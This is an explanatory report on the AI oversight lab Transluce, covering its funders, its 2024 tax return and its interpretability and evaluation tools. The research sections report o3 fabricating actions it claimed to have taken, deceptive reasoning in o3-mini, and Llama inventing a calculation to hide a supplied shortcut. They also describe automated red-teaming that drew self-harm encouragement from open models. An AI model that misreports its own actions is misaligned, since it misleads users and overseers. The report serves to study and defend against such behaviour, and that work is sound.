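# Philanthropic funding of the AI research lab Transluce, from its 2024 launch to 2026

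## The founding of Transluce and its named funders

Transluce is a US nonprofit research lab that builds software for understanding and overseeing AI systems. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), launched it in October 2024. Transluce tells prospective donors that its legal entity is Clarity AI Research Inc., which is a few months older than the lab. It is a 501(c)(3) charity, so it pays no income tax and its donors can deduct their gifts. Philanthropy has paid for most of its work. The donors' identities matter more than at most charities because Transluce tests models made by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and employees of both were among its donors in 2025, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

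### The founders and their field

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a neural network. It contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how signals pass through layers of simple units called neurons. Anyone who has the weights can look at them, but nobody can understand the model just by reading them. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Steinhardt gave an example in AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a fellowship programme. He had asked a model about himself and got the answer that it had no information about him, because it had been trained to hold back when it might state something false. Yet the model's internal representation of UC Berkeley, his employer, was active.

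Researchers can also intervene on what they find. One commenter on the lab's launch letter had asked Llama, Meta's openly available model, how many times the letter r occurs in "berry", and got the answer zero. The commenter used Transluce's viewer to find active neurons related to currency and Indian cities (rupees are abbreviated "Rs"), suppressed them, and got the right answer, two. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates the kind of intervention the lab wants to make routine.

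Transluce does both interpretability and evaluation, the broader activity of testing what an AI system can do or tends to do. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests systems it didn't develop. It may only need to send the model questions, whereas interpretability usually requires access to the model's weights.

Co-founder Jacob Steinhardt earned a doctorate at Stanford and did a postdoc at OpenAI, according to *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile by LawZero, another AI safety nonprofit. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that became an early research agenda for the field, and helped design MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. He had also worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Co-founder Sarah Schwettmann earned a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann*.

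Schwettmann's earlier project MAIA, which she led with Tamar Rott Shaham of MIT, is the clearest forerunner of the lab. *Automated Interpretability*, teaching material from the academic interpretability group Bau Lab, describes how it works. A researcher asks what a given neuron responds to, and the software passes the question to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles both images and text, along with a description of the available tools. GPT-4V then proposes inputs, checks how strongly the neuron reacts to each, and uses the results to design further experiments.

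### The argument of the launch letter

In their launch letter for Transluce, Steinhardt and Schwettmann wrote that people are adopting AI faster than any technology in recent memory, though even experts cannot reliably predict how a model will behave after release. They argued that whether a model is safe to release should therefore be a matter of public conversation, and that the public needs tools for that conversation.

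The founders proposed using AI to understand AI. A model's neuron activity fills megabytes, the number of possible prompts grows combinatorially, and the training data are as large as the internet, which is too much for people to study by hand. The founders wanted to train AI agents to study this material, explain it to humans and change it in response to their feedback. They cited the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's name for the observation that simple methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat hand-crafted ones. They argued that if this is why AI capabilities have advanced so fast, oversight should use the same approach.

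Steinhardt described one version of the method in the AI2050 interview. It searches a large set of examples for pairs that a model represents almost identically although they differ in meaning, such as a man proposing to a woman and a woman proposing to a man. A thousand examples yield about a million pairings, so even a modest data set holds many potential mistakes. A language model then looks for patterns in the suspicious pairs. Its suggestions are not always reliable, so the last step is to test them, which software can largely do by itself. For instance, if a vision model seems to confuse spatial relations, it should also do badly at telling which side of a lane marker a car is on. If that prediction comes true, the flaw is more likely to be general.

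This deals reasonably well with the worry that the explaining model may be wrong, at least where its explanations lead to checkable predictions. It is less clear that a small model can explain a much larger one. Steinhardt argued that a small model trained only to describe neurons can do better than ChatGPT, because the task is narrow and has abundant data. But in an earlier round of automated work, according to the Bau Lab's material, explanation scores fell sharply as the model under study grew. Among Transluce's first results, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 23 October 2024) reported descriptions of every neuron in a version of Llama that were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. This did not settle the question, because the explaining model and the model under study were both in the eight-billion-parameter class.

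The founders also wrote that companies that build AI systems cannot be the main judges of those systems' safety, because commercial priorities give them a conflict of interest. Transluce would therefore release its tools as open source, for outsiders to inspect, criticise and use.

One commenter on the letter objected that the public "will Goodhart any metric you hand over to it". Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A developer with a copy of a public test can retry in private until its model passes, whereas an evaluator that keeps the test and runs it as a service at least knows how many attempts the developer made. The objection seems strong against fixed tests but has less force against tools that search for new failures, since fixing those failures is the intended result. A developer could still train a model to appear free of problems when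 checked by one particular tool.

The letter also said that Transluce would first apply its tools in public to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, so that anyone could repeat the analysis and find its faults. It would work with AI companies and governments only after that vetting, to bring their internal assessments up to the public standard. The reasoning is that outsiders can't check a test that a company runs on an unreleased model, but they have some reason to trust the result if the method has already survived scrutiny elsewhere. The order was never absolute, since the founders mentioned at launch that their tools already extended to two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another commenter asked how that could work without the weights. Presumably it could for tools that study only what a model writes.

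### Why a charity

The letter contains little about legal form beyond a remark that an independent nonprofit can host a public discussion of best practice. Transluce made the case for being a nonprofit more fully in a later appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. It wrote that it builds its technology with philanthropic money "so that we can design it openly and in the public interest", and that donations let it keep putting that interest first "even when commercial incentives diverge".

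The appeal gives no specific examples, but a company selling evaluations would have reason to keep its best tools to itself and to evaluate a customer leniently when that customer's contract is up for renewal. It would also tend to study what somebody will pay for, and research into whether chatbots manipulate people has no obvious paying customer. Steinhardt made a related point in the interview when he called the resources that go into training models and into understanding them "very asymmetric".

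As a charity, Transluce has no shareholders who expect a return, but it still needs income. It wanted donations both to shield it from outside pressure and to give it time to turn its earned revenue, then about a fifth of its funding, into a sustainable business. These purposes may conflict, since earning money from companies and governments exposes the lab to the pressures that donations were supposed to keep away. Donors have preferences too. Transluce's policy is to refuse money that would give a funder editorial control or put any area of research off limits, but the lab may still want to stay on good terms with donors who may give again.

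### Schmidt Sciences

Steinhardt and Schwettmann named no donors in the letter. In a mirrored copy of its company page, Transluce thanks "a variety of philanthropists and foundations," including Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. The list may not be complete, and it doesn't include amounts.

Schmidt Sciences is the scientific philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, and his wife Wendy. According to Schmidt Sciences, the couple set it up in 2024 from the science work of an earlier organisation, Schmidt Futures. It funds astrophysics, biology and climate research as well as AI, and gives much of its AI money through fellowships and open calls for proposals. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes a 2026 call for work on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced AI systems, which is close to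 Transluce's own field.

This funder had chosen Steinhardt for a fellowship before the lab existed. On 4 March 2024, Schmidt Sciences (2024) named him as one of 19 early-career fellows in the 2023 cohort of AI2050, a programme to which the Schmidts have committed $125 million over five years. Each fellow could receive up to $300,000 over two years. The cohort shared at most $5.5 million, so the average award was at most about $289,000. The announcement has no figure for Steinhardt alone.

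That award was not a grant to Transluce and does not count towards the lab's income. Schmidt Sciences' entry for the fellowship, *Jacob Steinhardt*, lists UC Berkeley as his institution. But his AI2050 project was to use language models to investigate and explain the behaviour of the most advanced models, which is more or less what he and Schwettmann then founded Transluce to do. In a release of 10 December 2024, Schmidt Sciences cited him as an example of the programme's influence and described him as co-founder of Transluce, but did not mention a grant to the lab. No amount for its support of Transluce turned up in its announcements.

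James Manyika, who co-chairs AI2050 with Eric Schmidt, is also a senior vice president at Google, one of the AI developers that Transluce names in its independence policy. Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees, but it counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave. Schmidt had left Google years before, so a gift from his philanthropy would seem to fall outside the published share. This definition is defensible, but the percentage doesn't capture all funding from people with a background in the AI industry.

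### Halcyon Futures and the board seat

Halcyon Futures is a much smaller funder that looks for accomplished people in business, technology and policy and helps them start organisations or change careers, with grants, advice and incubation. Mike McCormick founded it in 2023 after a career in venture capital. He had been a partner at GPV, a firm managing more than $1 billion, according to MATS's *Mike McCormick*. Halcyon began as a nonprofit and later added an investment fund, which The Delphi Podcast presents as a reversal of the usual model. McCormick's profile on Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* credits Halcyon with helping to launch more than 20 organisations and companies in two years.

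Its tax return for 2024 includes a grant to Transluce under the registered name. Grantable's *Halcyon Futures Inc*, a summary of the return on a grant-search site, has the three grants that Halcyon made that year:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Center for New Data | $100,000 | General support |
| Clarity AI Research Inc. (Transluce) | $65,000 | General support |
| Manifold for Charity | $20,000 | General support |

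"General support" means the lab could spend the money as it saw fit. Halcyon's three grants came to $185,000, or 11% of its total expenses of about $1.7 million. It paid its two salaried leaders more than twice as much as it gave in grants. Halcyon therefore probably helps new organisations mainly with its staff's time and contacts, and its help to Transluce may have been worth more than $65,000. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, credits Halcyon with having "helped launch" the lab. Halcyon's revenue in 2024 was $2.1 million, of which about $90,000 came from investments. Most of the rest presumably came from other donors, whom Grantable's summary does not identify.

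Granted AI, another grant-search site, lists Transluce in the portfolio of Halcyon's venture fund. The wording is probably loose, because a charity has no shares to sell. The same list includes Goodfire, a commercial interpretability company.

Transluce's 2024 tax return reportedly also lists McCormick as a director. The directors of a US charity approve its budget and choose its chief executive, and the law requires them to act in the charity's interest, whoever else employs them. A funder on the board learns of plans early and can argue against them, but a single director normally has only one vote. New organisations often invite early backers onto their boards because they want experienced help, which would fit how Halcyon works. A board seat doesn't show how much money a funder gave, or that the funder had a say in a particular piece of research.

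The November 2026 version of Transluce's conflict-of-interest rules covers board members. Anyone who carries out or oversees an evaluation must report potential conflicts, and nobody with a significant financial interest in an AI developer may evaluate that developer's systems. The rules define an "AI developer" as a company that makes frontier models, the most capable ones on the market. A stake in an interpretability company such as Goodfire would therefore not count, even though such a company could gain or lose from what Transluce decides to give away for free. This gap in the definition is not evidence that McCormick or anyone else has taken advantage of it.

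## What the 2024 tax return shows about the money

Transluce's first Form 990, the yearly return that US charities file on their income, spending and directors, covers 29 May to 31 December 2024. That period includes the months before the public launch and the first weeks after it. Steinhardt signed the return on 14 November 2025. Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' filings, has a copy with the raw data fields.

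### Income

Donors gave Transluce $6,870,000 in those seven months. The lab also had $34,945 of investment income and $4,581 of miscellaneous income, for a total of $6,909,526. It reported no revenue from selling services. It listed all the donations under "all other contributions" and left the lines for government grants, membership dues and fundraising events empty.

The donations probably came as a fairly small number of large cash gifts, because their total is a multiple of $10,000. Hundreds of small online gifts would hardly ever add up to such a round number. Gifts of shares seldom have a round value either, and the return has no entry for them.

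The money had also arrived by the end of the year. Transluce uses accrual accounting, under which a charity can count a gift as income when the donor promises it, but its balance sheet shows no unpaid pledges. It had $1,271,735 in ordinary bank accounts and $3,884,945 in savings. The savings figure is exactly $3,850,000 plus the year's investment income. At 5% interest, $3,850,000 would take a little over nine weeks to earn that much, so Transluce probably had most of its savings by the end of October. If so, donors had given much of the money before the lab had published more than its first results.

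### Spending and reserves

Transluce spent $1,695,493, about a quarter of what it took in:

| Category | Amount | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, including payroll taxes and benefits | $788,939 | 47% |
| Information technology | $482,543 | 28% |
| Other outside services | $140,303 | 8% |
| Office space | $129,364 | 8% |
| Travel | $72,545 | 4% |
| Legal fees | $56,729 | 3% |
| Everything else | $25,070 | 1% |

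The lab had seven employees. It paid Schwettmann $197,271 and Steinhardt $168,792, including benefits, and paid its other employees $344,750 in wages. It spent more on information technology than on those wages. The return doesn't itemise the technology spending, but Transluce assigned 99% of it to research rather than administration. Computing is the most likely explanation, since the lab's first results included a description of every neuron in a version of Llama.

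Transluce spent $76,418 on fundraising, or about one cent for each dollar raised. Most of that was for the founders' time, and none went to professional fundraisers. Such a low cost is more consistent with a few large gifts than with a public campaign.

At the end of the year, the lab had net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $5,214,033, nearly all in cash. Its liabilities were $1.1 million, almost all of it future rent on its office lease, and the balance sheet includes an offsetting asset of almost the same size.

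Transluce's spending in 2024 averaged about $238,000 a month. At that rate, its year-end reserves would have lasted almost 22 months, until about the end of October 2026. The actual time was probably shorter, because a lab that is hiring spends more at the end of its first year than at the beginning. In a later appeal on Manifund, Transluce had a fundraising target of $11 million for one year, nearly four times its annualized 2024 spending. If its costs had risen to that level, the 2024 reserves would have lasted less than six months.

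None of Transluce's net assets carried donor restrictions, which are legal conditions such as a requirement to spend a gift on one project. Transluce was therefore free to choose how to use the $5.2 million it had left. Some gifts could have carried conditions that the lab met before the end of the year, and donors could have had informal expectations that a balance sheet doesn't show.

### Why the return has no donor names

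Charities report their large donors to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on an attachment called Schedule B. For most charities, the IRS removes the donors' names before it releases the return. Transluce had to file a Schedule B, and Siviq's copy shows "restricted" in place of each donor's name, address and amount. This is routine and doesn't mean that Transluce asked for special secrecy.

Even the IRS may not have a full list of donors. The usual threshold for Schedule B is $5,000, but the accounting firm Schneider Downs describes a special rule that lets some charities list only donors who gave more than 2% of the year's contributions. For Transluce in 2024, that threshold would be $137,400. The return doesn't show whether the lab used this rule.

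Transluce states on the return that it will provide its financial statements on request. An independent accountant audited them. Audited statements often show what share of a charity's income came from its largest donors, without naming them, so they might provide some of the information missing from the return.

### What the public support test reveals

Another attachment, Schedule A, gives indirect information about the donors. It contains the public support test, which separates charities with broad support from private foundations, which typically depend on one family or company. According to the IRS (2026), a charity normally passes if at least a third of its support comes from governments, the general public and other public charities. The calculation covers five years, or the charity's whole existence if it is younger than that.

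The test counts a large private donor's gifts as public support only up to a limit of 2% of the charity's total support, and anything beyond that is "excess". In one IRS example, the limit is $12,000 and a foundation has given $80,000, so the excess is $68,000. The charity adds up the excess from all such donors and reports only the sum. It keeps the list of names in its own records, and the IRS warns it not to file the list because the public might be able to see it.

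Transluce's total support, which is its donations plus its investment income, was $6,904,945. Two per cent of that is $138,099. The excess it reported was $161,901, and the two amounts add up to $300,000, to the dollar.

One private donor who gave $300,000 would produce exactly this result. Two donors above the limit would have had to give $438,099 between them, and three would have had to give $576,198. No number of donors from two to ten gives a total in whole thousands of dollars. Since the other known amounts are round, a single donor is by far the most likely explanation, though this is an inference from the arithmetic. It doesn't identify the donor, who could be a person, a company, a foundation or a married couple, whose gifts the IRS treats as coming from one person.

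By the same arithmetic, no other private donor can have given more than $300,000 directly, because a gift that size would alone have produced a larger excess than Transluce reported. Halcyon's $65,000, which is below the limit, accounts for about 1% of the other $6,570,000. If the remaining $6,505,000 had all come from private donors who stayed within the limit, there would have been at least 48 of them, each giving close to $138,099. That is hard to believe of a new lab that spent $76,418 on fundraising.

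The 2% limit doesn't apply to money from governments or from other publicly supported charities. Transluce reported no government grants, so most of its money very probably came through other charities. These may include grantmakers that raise money from many people and sponsors of donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends where the money should go, but the sponsoring charity is the legal giver. If someone had given Transluce $3 million of its 2024 total from a personal bank account, about $2.86 million would have counted as excess, but none would have if the same person had recommended the gift from a donor-advised fund at a publicly supported sponsor.

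For this reason, the test is a poor guide to how many people fund a charity. On Transluce's figures, 97% of its support was public, far above the required third. The return doesn't give a percentage because the IRS tells charities in their first five years to leave that part blank. A handful of wealthy people could have given nearly all of this public support through donor-advised funds, so the 97% is consistent with the small number of large gifts that the rest of the return suggests.

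The inference depends on Transluce having classified its donors correctly. If it mistook a private foundation for a public charity, the excess is too low and the $300,000 ceiling is wrong. Such a mistake might go unnoticed for a while, since a new charity keeps its public status during its first five years regardless of the calculation's result. The rules also let a charity leave certain unusually large and unexpected gifts out of the test, which could have hidden a big private donor, but Transluce left none out, since the contributions on its Schedule A equal those on its main return.

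### Matching grants in funders' records

Researchers can sometimes identify a charity's donors from the donors' own records. Private foundations must list their grants on their tax returns, which are public, and many other grantmakers publish their grants voluntarily. Any search has to include Transluce's registered name, Clarity AI Research.

The only confirmed grant from 2024 is Halcyon's $65,000, which appears in Grantable's summary of Halcyon's return. Transluce's own return lists McCormick as an unpaid director who worked about an hour a week, and lists two of the board's three voting members as independent.

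The Schmidt money is harder to trace. According to its *FAQs*, Schmidt Sciences is a subsidiary of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, so a grant to Transluce could be on that fund's return. The fund, a private foundation, had assets of $1.59 billion at the end of 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*. That year it made 379 grants worth $244.1 million. Grantable's *The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for* (the site cuts the name short) lists the ten largest, and Transluce is not among the recipients.

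Transluce's absence from the ranking is weak evidence that the fund gave it nothing in 2024. The public support test implies that no private foundation gave Transluce more than $300,000 directly that year, and the smallest grant in the ranking is $800,000, so a grant from the fund would be too small to appear. The ranking also looks incomplete, because every recipient's name begins with B or C. The fund may have given Transluce a modest grant in 2024, or the Schmidts may have given through another charity or in another year. If Schmidt Sciences gave Transluce millions of dollars in 2024, the money almost certainly did not come directly from its parent foundation.

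Transluce's partial list of funders doesn't include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two other large funders of AI safety work. Steinhardt's past work for Open Philanthropy isn't evidence that it gave Transluce a grant.

Manifund's database Trace combines many of these records. Its sources include both funders as well as Schmidt Sciences, IRS filings and recipients' disclosures, and most were updated in late August 2026. Manifund warns that some of the data is preliminary and that Trace includes its own estimates for funders that don't report their donations. An entry in Trace would be a good lead, but the funder's own record would be better proof.

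Donor-advised funds limit what any such search can find. A sponsor's tax return lists the charities that received its grants but not who recommended each grant, so even someone who found a $2 million payment to Clarity AI Research would learn only which institution sent the money.

### Comparison with Epoch AI

The recipient usually knows who the donor is and can publish the name if the donor agrees. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, does this on its *Funders* page, which lists donations of $70,000 or more by donor, month and amount. The largest is $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The page also names people who gave through donor-advised funds, including Jaan Tallinn ($600,000 in January 2025) and Carl Shulman ($100,000 in March 2023).

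Epoch AI's disclosure has gaps too. Its December 2025 entry for Schmidt Sciences lists a purpose but no amount, so this funder's gifts are hard to measure at more than one charity. Epoch AI also lists companies that have paid for or collaborated on its work, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but doesn't say how much any of them paid. If Transluce adopted Epoch AI's $70,000 threshold, its list would include the presumed $300,000 donor but not Halcyon, which gave $65,000.

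Donors can have good reasons to stay anonymous. They may not want requests from other charities, and someone who works at an AI company may not want colleagues to know that they fund its critics. A charity that published every donor's name might lose some gifts. But without names, outsiders have to rely on Transluce's account of which donors might have a conflict of interest.

Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees, which was over a third for 2025. This is in one respect more useful than Epoch AI's donor list, where a reader would have to look up each donor's employer to work out a similar figure. But the November 2026 version of Transluce's independence policy has no percentage for 2024, so it is not public how much of the first $6.87 million came from people at the companies whose models Transluce tests.

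## Research and tools from October 2024 to the end of 2025

Transluce released three tools with its launch letter on 23 October 2024: a method for describing neurons, an interface called Monitor, and the first investigator agents. In 2025 it published a study of OpenAI's o3, a method for finding rare behaviours, and several papers on describing a model's internal activity in words, according to *Research*, Transluce's dated list of its reports. The lab also released Docent, which analyses transcripts of AI agents.

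### Neuron descriptions

A neuron's activation is a number that changes with every token (a word or part of a word) the model processes. A good description of the neuron should let someone predict that number for text they haven't seen, and Choi and colleagues scored descriptions by how accurate those predictions were.

Transluce began by running a large collection of chats and web pages through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recording the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly. An explainer model received 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most active tokens marked, and proposed 25 descriptions of the neuron. A simulator model then used each description to predict the neuron's activation, on a scale from 0 to 10, for every token in 25 new excerpts, of which 20 activated the neuron strongly and five were random. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and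 real activations, which is 1 for a perfect description and about 0 for a useless one. The random excerpts lower the scores of vague descriptions, which lead the simulator to predict activity where there is none.

One example is neuron 8883 in layer 31. Its top excerpts seem to have nothing in common: a legal notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian answer about data sets, an Italian sentence about black holes and a software bug report. The explainer's guess that the neuron responds to technical or context-specific words scored 0.04. A guess about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and one about capital letters such as "A" and "B" scored 0.28. The highest-scoring guess, at 0.86, was word fragments like "ab", "stab" and "LAB", a pattern a person could easily have missed. The notice contains "ABLE", the bug report "NOTABUG" and the Italian sentence "stabilito".

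Choi and colleagues compared their automatic descriptions with a human expert's on 100 random neurons. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for the expert's, and scored higher on 75 of the neurons. But the expert, one of the authors, tried about three descriptions per neuron, while the software tried 25. The simulator used for scoring had also been trained on descriptions from a similar explainer, so it may have favoured the style of the automatic ones. With a simulator that had no such training, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34, a smaller but still statistically significant gap.

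The software's advantage in cost is much clearer. Describing all 458,752 neurons cost about $21,000 in fees and computing time, or 4.6 cents each. The total is equivalent to about 4% of what Transluce spent on information technology in 2024. The expert needed 3.6 minutes per neuron, so one person would have needed more than 13 years of full-time work, or more than 26 to cover both the positive and the negative activations, as the software did.

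OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* had already used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. Choi and colleagues put the average score of those descriptions at 0.151, but the comparison with 0.61 is rough because the model and the data were both different. Their own scores rest mostly on the excerpts that activate a neuron most, and they sometimes found that a behaviour depended on weaker activity. The descriptions also cover only what a neuron responds to, not how the model uses it to reach an answer.

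### Monitor

Monitor lets a user search these descriptions, see which groups of neurons were active during a conversation, and strengthen or suppress them. In the best-known demonstration, Transluce's researchers examined why Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They traced the error to neurons related to dates (as a date, 9.11 does come after 9.9), and suppressing those neurons corrected the answer.

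In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) later reported more evidence for this explanation, although it came from the same lab. Using a different method on the same model, they found date-related concepts among the most active ones in over 90% of such comparisons.

Monitor is less reliable as a general diagnostic tool. Choi and colleagues reported that its automatic grouping sometimes missed the informative clusters, and that some "bible" neurons were active on text unrelated to the Bible. In both the decimal example and the letter-counting anecdote from the launch letter's comments, the user already knew the answer was wrong, and finding an unknown fault is harder.

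### Investigator agents

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) aimed to find unnoticed faults in language models by training another model, the investigator. Given a description of a behaviour, the investigator writes a prompt that should make a target model show it. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, but it is easy to send the target a prompt and record its response. The researchers therefore collected many prompts with the target's responses and trained the investigator to guess the prompt from the response. They then rewarded it for prompts that made the desired response more probable.

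With only that reward, the investigator often learned to ask the target to repeat the desired text, which works but reveals nothing. Li and colleagues added rounds of training that penalised strategies it had already found, to push it towards others. To get "over the lazy dog", for example, an investigator can write "The quick brown fox jumps" and let the target finish the sentence. The training objective also favoured fluent language, because earlier methods often produced gibberish that a developer could easily filter out.

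For broader behaviours, another model judged whether the response met a written criterion, such as claiming that veins look blue because of deoxygenated blood. The investigators got Llama to make such false statements in 85% of attempts, and they succeeded more than 80% of the time with odd behaviours taken from a psychology manual. The 85% figure measures how well the investigators search, not how often Llama makes false statements in ordinary conversations.

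The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. Its investigators sent only a single prompt, and *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) studied the same problem in longer exchanges. *AuditBench* (2026) instead used an off-the-shelf Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as its investigator, giving it tools to question models with hidden behaviours and examine their activations. If general models keep improving at this job, training a specialist investigator may become less worthwhile, but a specialist can learn from far more experiments on a particular target.

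### Docent

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, often using tools such as a web browser. A benchmark score shows how often the agent succeeded, but the reasons are in its transcripts, each of which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*. On 24 March 2025, Meng, Huang and colleagues released Docent, software for analyzing these transcripts (*Introducing Docent*, 2025).

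Docent uses language models to summarise transcripts, group them and search them for patterns that a user describes in plain words. Counting a behaviour requires a stricter definition than searching for it. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann noted that even people find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. Docent helps the user turn a vague idea like this into a rubric, a detailed decision procedure that a language model applies to every transcript. Users can also label individual runs by hand, according to Transluce's documentation.

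The launch report, *Introducing Docent*, said the tool had found agents on InterCode, a coding benchmark, calling software packages that the test environment didn't have. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, so the old score partly reflected a badly prepared test.

In *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), Transluce investigated why GPT-5.1 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, had scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Transluce reran the test, got a gap of 11.4 points and used Docent to compare failed runs with successful ones. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, against 29% for the older one, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher. This comparison probably leaves out many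 of the longest tasks, so it doesn't establish which model is better overall, but it makes a general decline in ability look unlikely.

Outside researchers have used Docent in published work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares AI agents across benchmarks, applied it to runs from four of them. The researchers dropped one benchmark, which left 1,634 transcripts in their analysis of reliability and failures. They used Docent to flag behaviours such as self-correction, then checked whether agents that showed these behaviours succeeded more often. GPT-5 made the judgements, so the findings depend on how well it applied the rubrics.

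That dependence is a problem for the whole approach. A claim that agents cheated in 4% of runs is only as reliable as the judge, whereas anyone can check a fix like the one for InterCode by rerunning the test. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of the field, still listed the validity of analytical claims among the field's open problems in November 2026.

### The study of o3

On 16 April 2025, Transluce published its tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It found that o3 persistently made up actions that it said it had taken to fulfil users' requests. The version tested had no tool for running code, so any claim that it had run code was false.

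The missing tool made the finding clear but also limits how widely it applies. According to OpenAI's system card, the released o3 could browse the web and run Python, so many of the same statements would have been true in normal use, although a model can still claim to have done something that none of its tools allow.

OpenAI's own measurements are consistent with a broader accuracy problem in o3. On the company's internal PersonQA test, o3 had a hallucination rate of 0.33, compared with 0.16 for the earlier o1, according to figures reproduced on the blog of Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. o3 also gave more correct answers (0.59 against 0.47), and OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. Willison wasn't sure that the rise in hallucinations deserved dozens of headlines. PersonQA doesn't test whether a model reports its own actions honestly, so these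 figures support Transluce's finding only indirectly.

People disagree about what causes the behaviour. Halstead and Westover studied a related model, o3-mini, and argued that its written reasoning often shows intentional deception when it faces a task beyond its abilities. A more innocent explanation is that the model is imitating human writing. A programmer who says "I ran this and it worked" is usually telling the truth, but a model trained on human writing may produce the same sentence because it fits the situation. The user is misled either way, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix the behaviour.

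### PRBO and rare behaviours

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations will probably miss it, but a product with a million conversations a day will produce about 100 cases. Rare behaviours also make it hard to train investigator agents, because reinforcement learning rewards an agent when it succeeds, and an agent that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

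Transluce's answer, published on 5 June 2025, was the propensity bound (PRBO), a lower limit on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language. In a simplified case, researchers have one example of a harmful response, which the target model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing after a certain prompt. The target therefore misbehaves at least that often after that prompt, and more often if other responses are also harmful. If a reworded prompt raises the probability to one in 100,000, the agent can be rewarded for the progress, even though the behaviour would almost certainly not appear in a few hundred samples.

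The lab used PRBO on openly available Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. According to *3b1b Talent*, a recruiting page from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, the agents found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. Grant Sanderson, who runs the channel, commented there that frontier developers face the same problem of very sparse rewards when training models.

This shows that the behaviour exists, but PRBO doesn't measure how often real users write similar prompts, so it doesn't show how many people would encounter the behaviour.

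Transluce returned to the subject on a larger scale in July 2026 with *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. Some patterns appeared in about 1% of responses and others nearly every time. The researchers also found that automated searches exploit gaps in a judge's instructions. Their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and they needed several rounds of human review to correct such mistakes. Success rates from earlier automated searches, including Transluce's own, therefore deserve some caution.

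PRBO was an early contribution to a fast-moving field, and others have built similar tools. Anthropic's Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released *Bloom*, open-source software that measures how often a chosen behaviour occurs and how severe it is. *BLOOM-WILT* built on it and raised the average presence of self-harm encouragement in one small model's responses from 51% to 100%, more than any other method in its comparison.

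In September 2025 Transluce also reported that small specialised models could find weaknesses in the safeguards of every frontier system it tested.

### Putting activations into words

Transluce's launch tools used one model to describe another's neurons. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to describe itself by training models to explain what their internal features represent, how their activations affect one another, and which words in a prompt influenced an answer. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. This suggests that similarity to the model being explained may matter more than capability, which bears on the old doubt about whether a small model can explain a large one. But the training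 examples came from existing interpretability techniques, so the explanations may inherit those techniques' errors.

Huang and colleagues' predictive concept decoder, published in December 2025, is trained mostly on ordinary web text. While Llama processes a passage, an encoder reduces its activations at each token to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A decoder receives only those concepts and learns to predict the text that follows. The researchers then train the decoder to answer questions, such as what Llama has assumed about a user. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to fit a particular answer. A person can also inspect the concepts behind any answer.

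In one experiment, Huang and colleagues asked Llama for large prime numbers that it couldn't give unaided, such as the 9,950th, and supplied each answer as a "top-secret shortcut". Llama used the answers, but when asked whether it had taken a shortcut, it tended to describe a clever calculation it hadn't done, much as o3 described actions it hadn't taken. The decoder revealed the shortcut far more often. But the best-performing version of the decoder had no 16-concept limit, so it produced no short list for a person to check. An earlier method, LatentQA, came a close second and doesn't produce such a list either.

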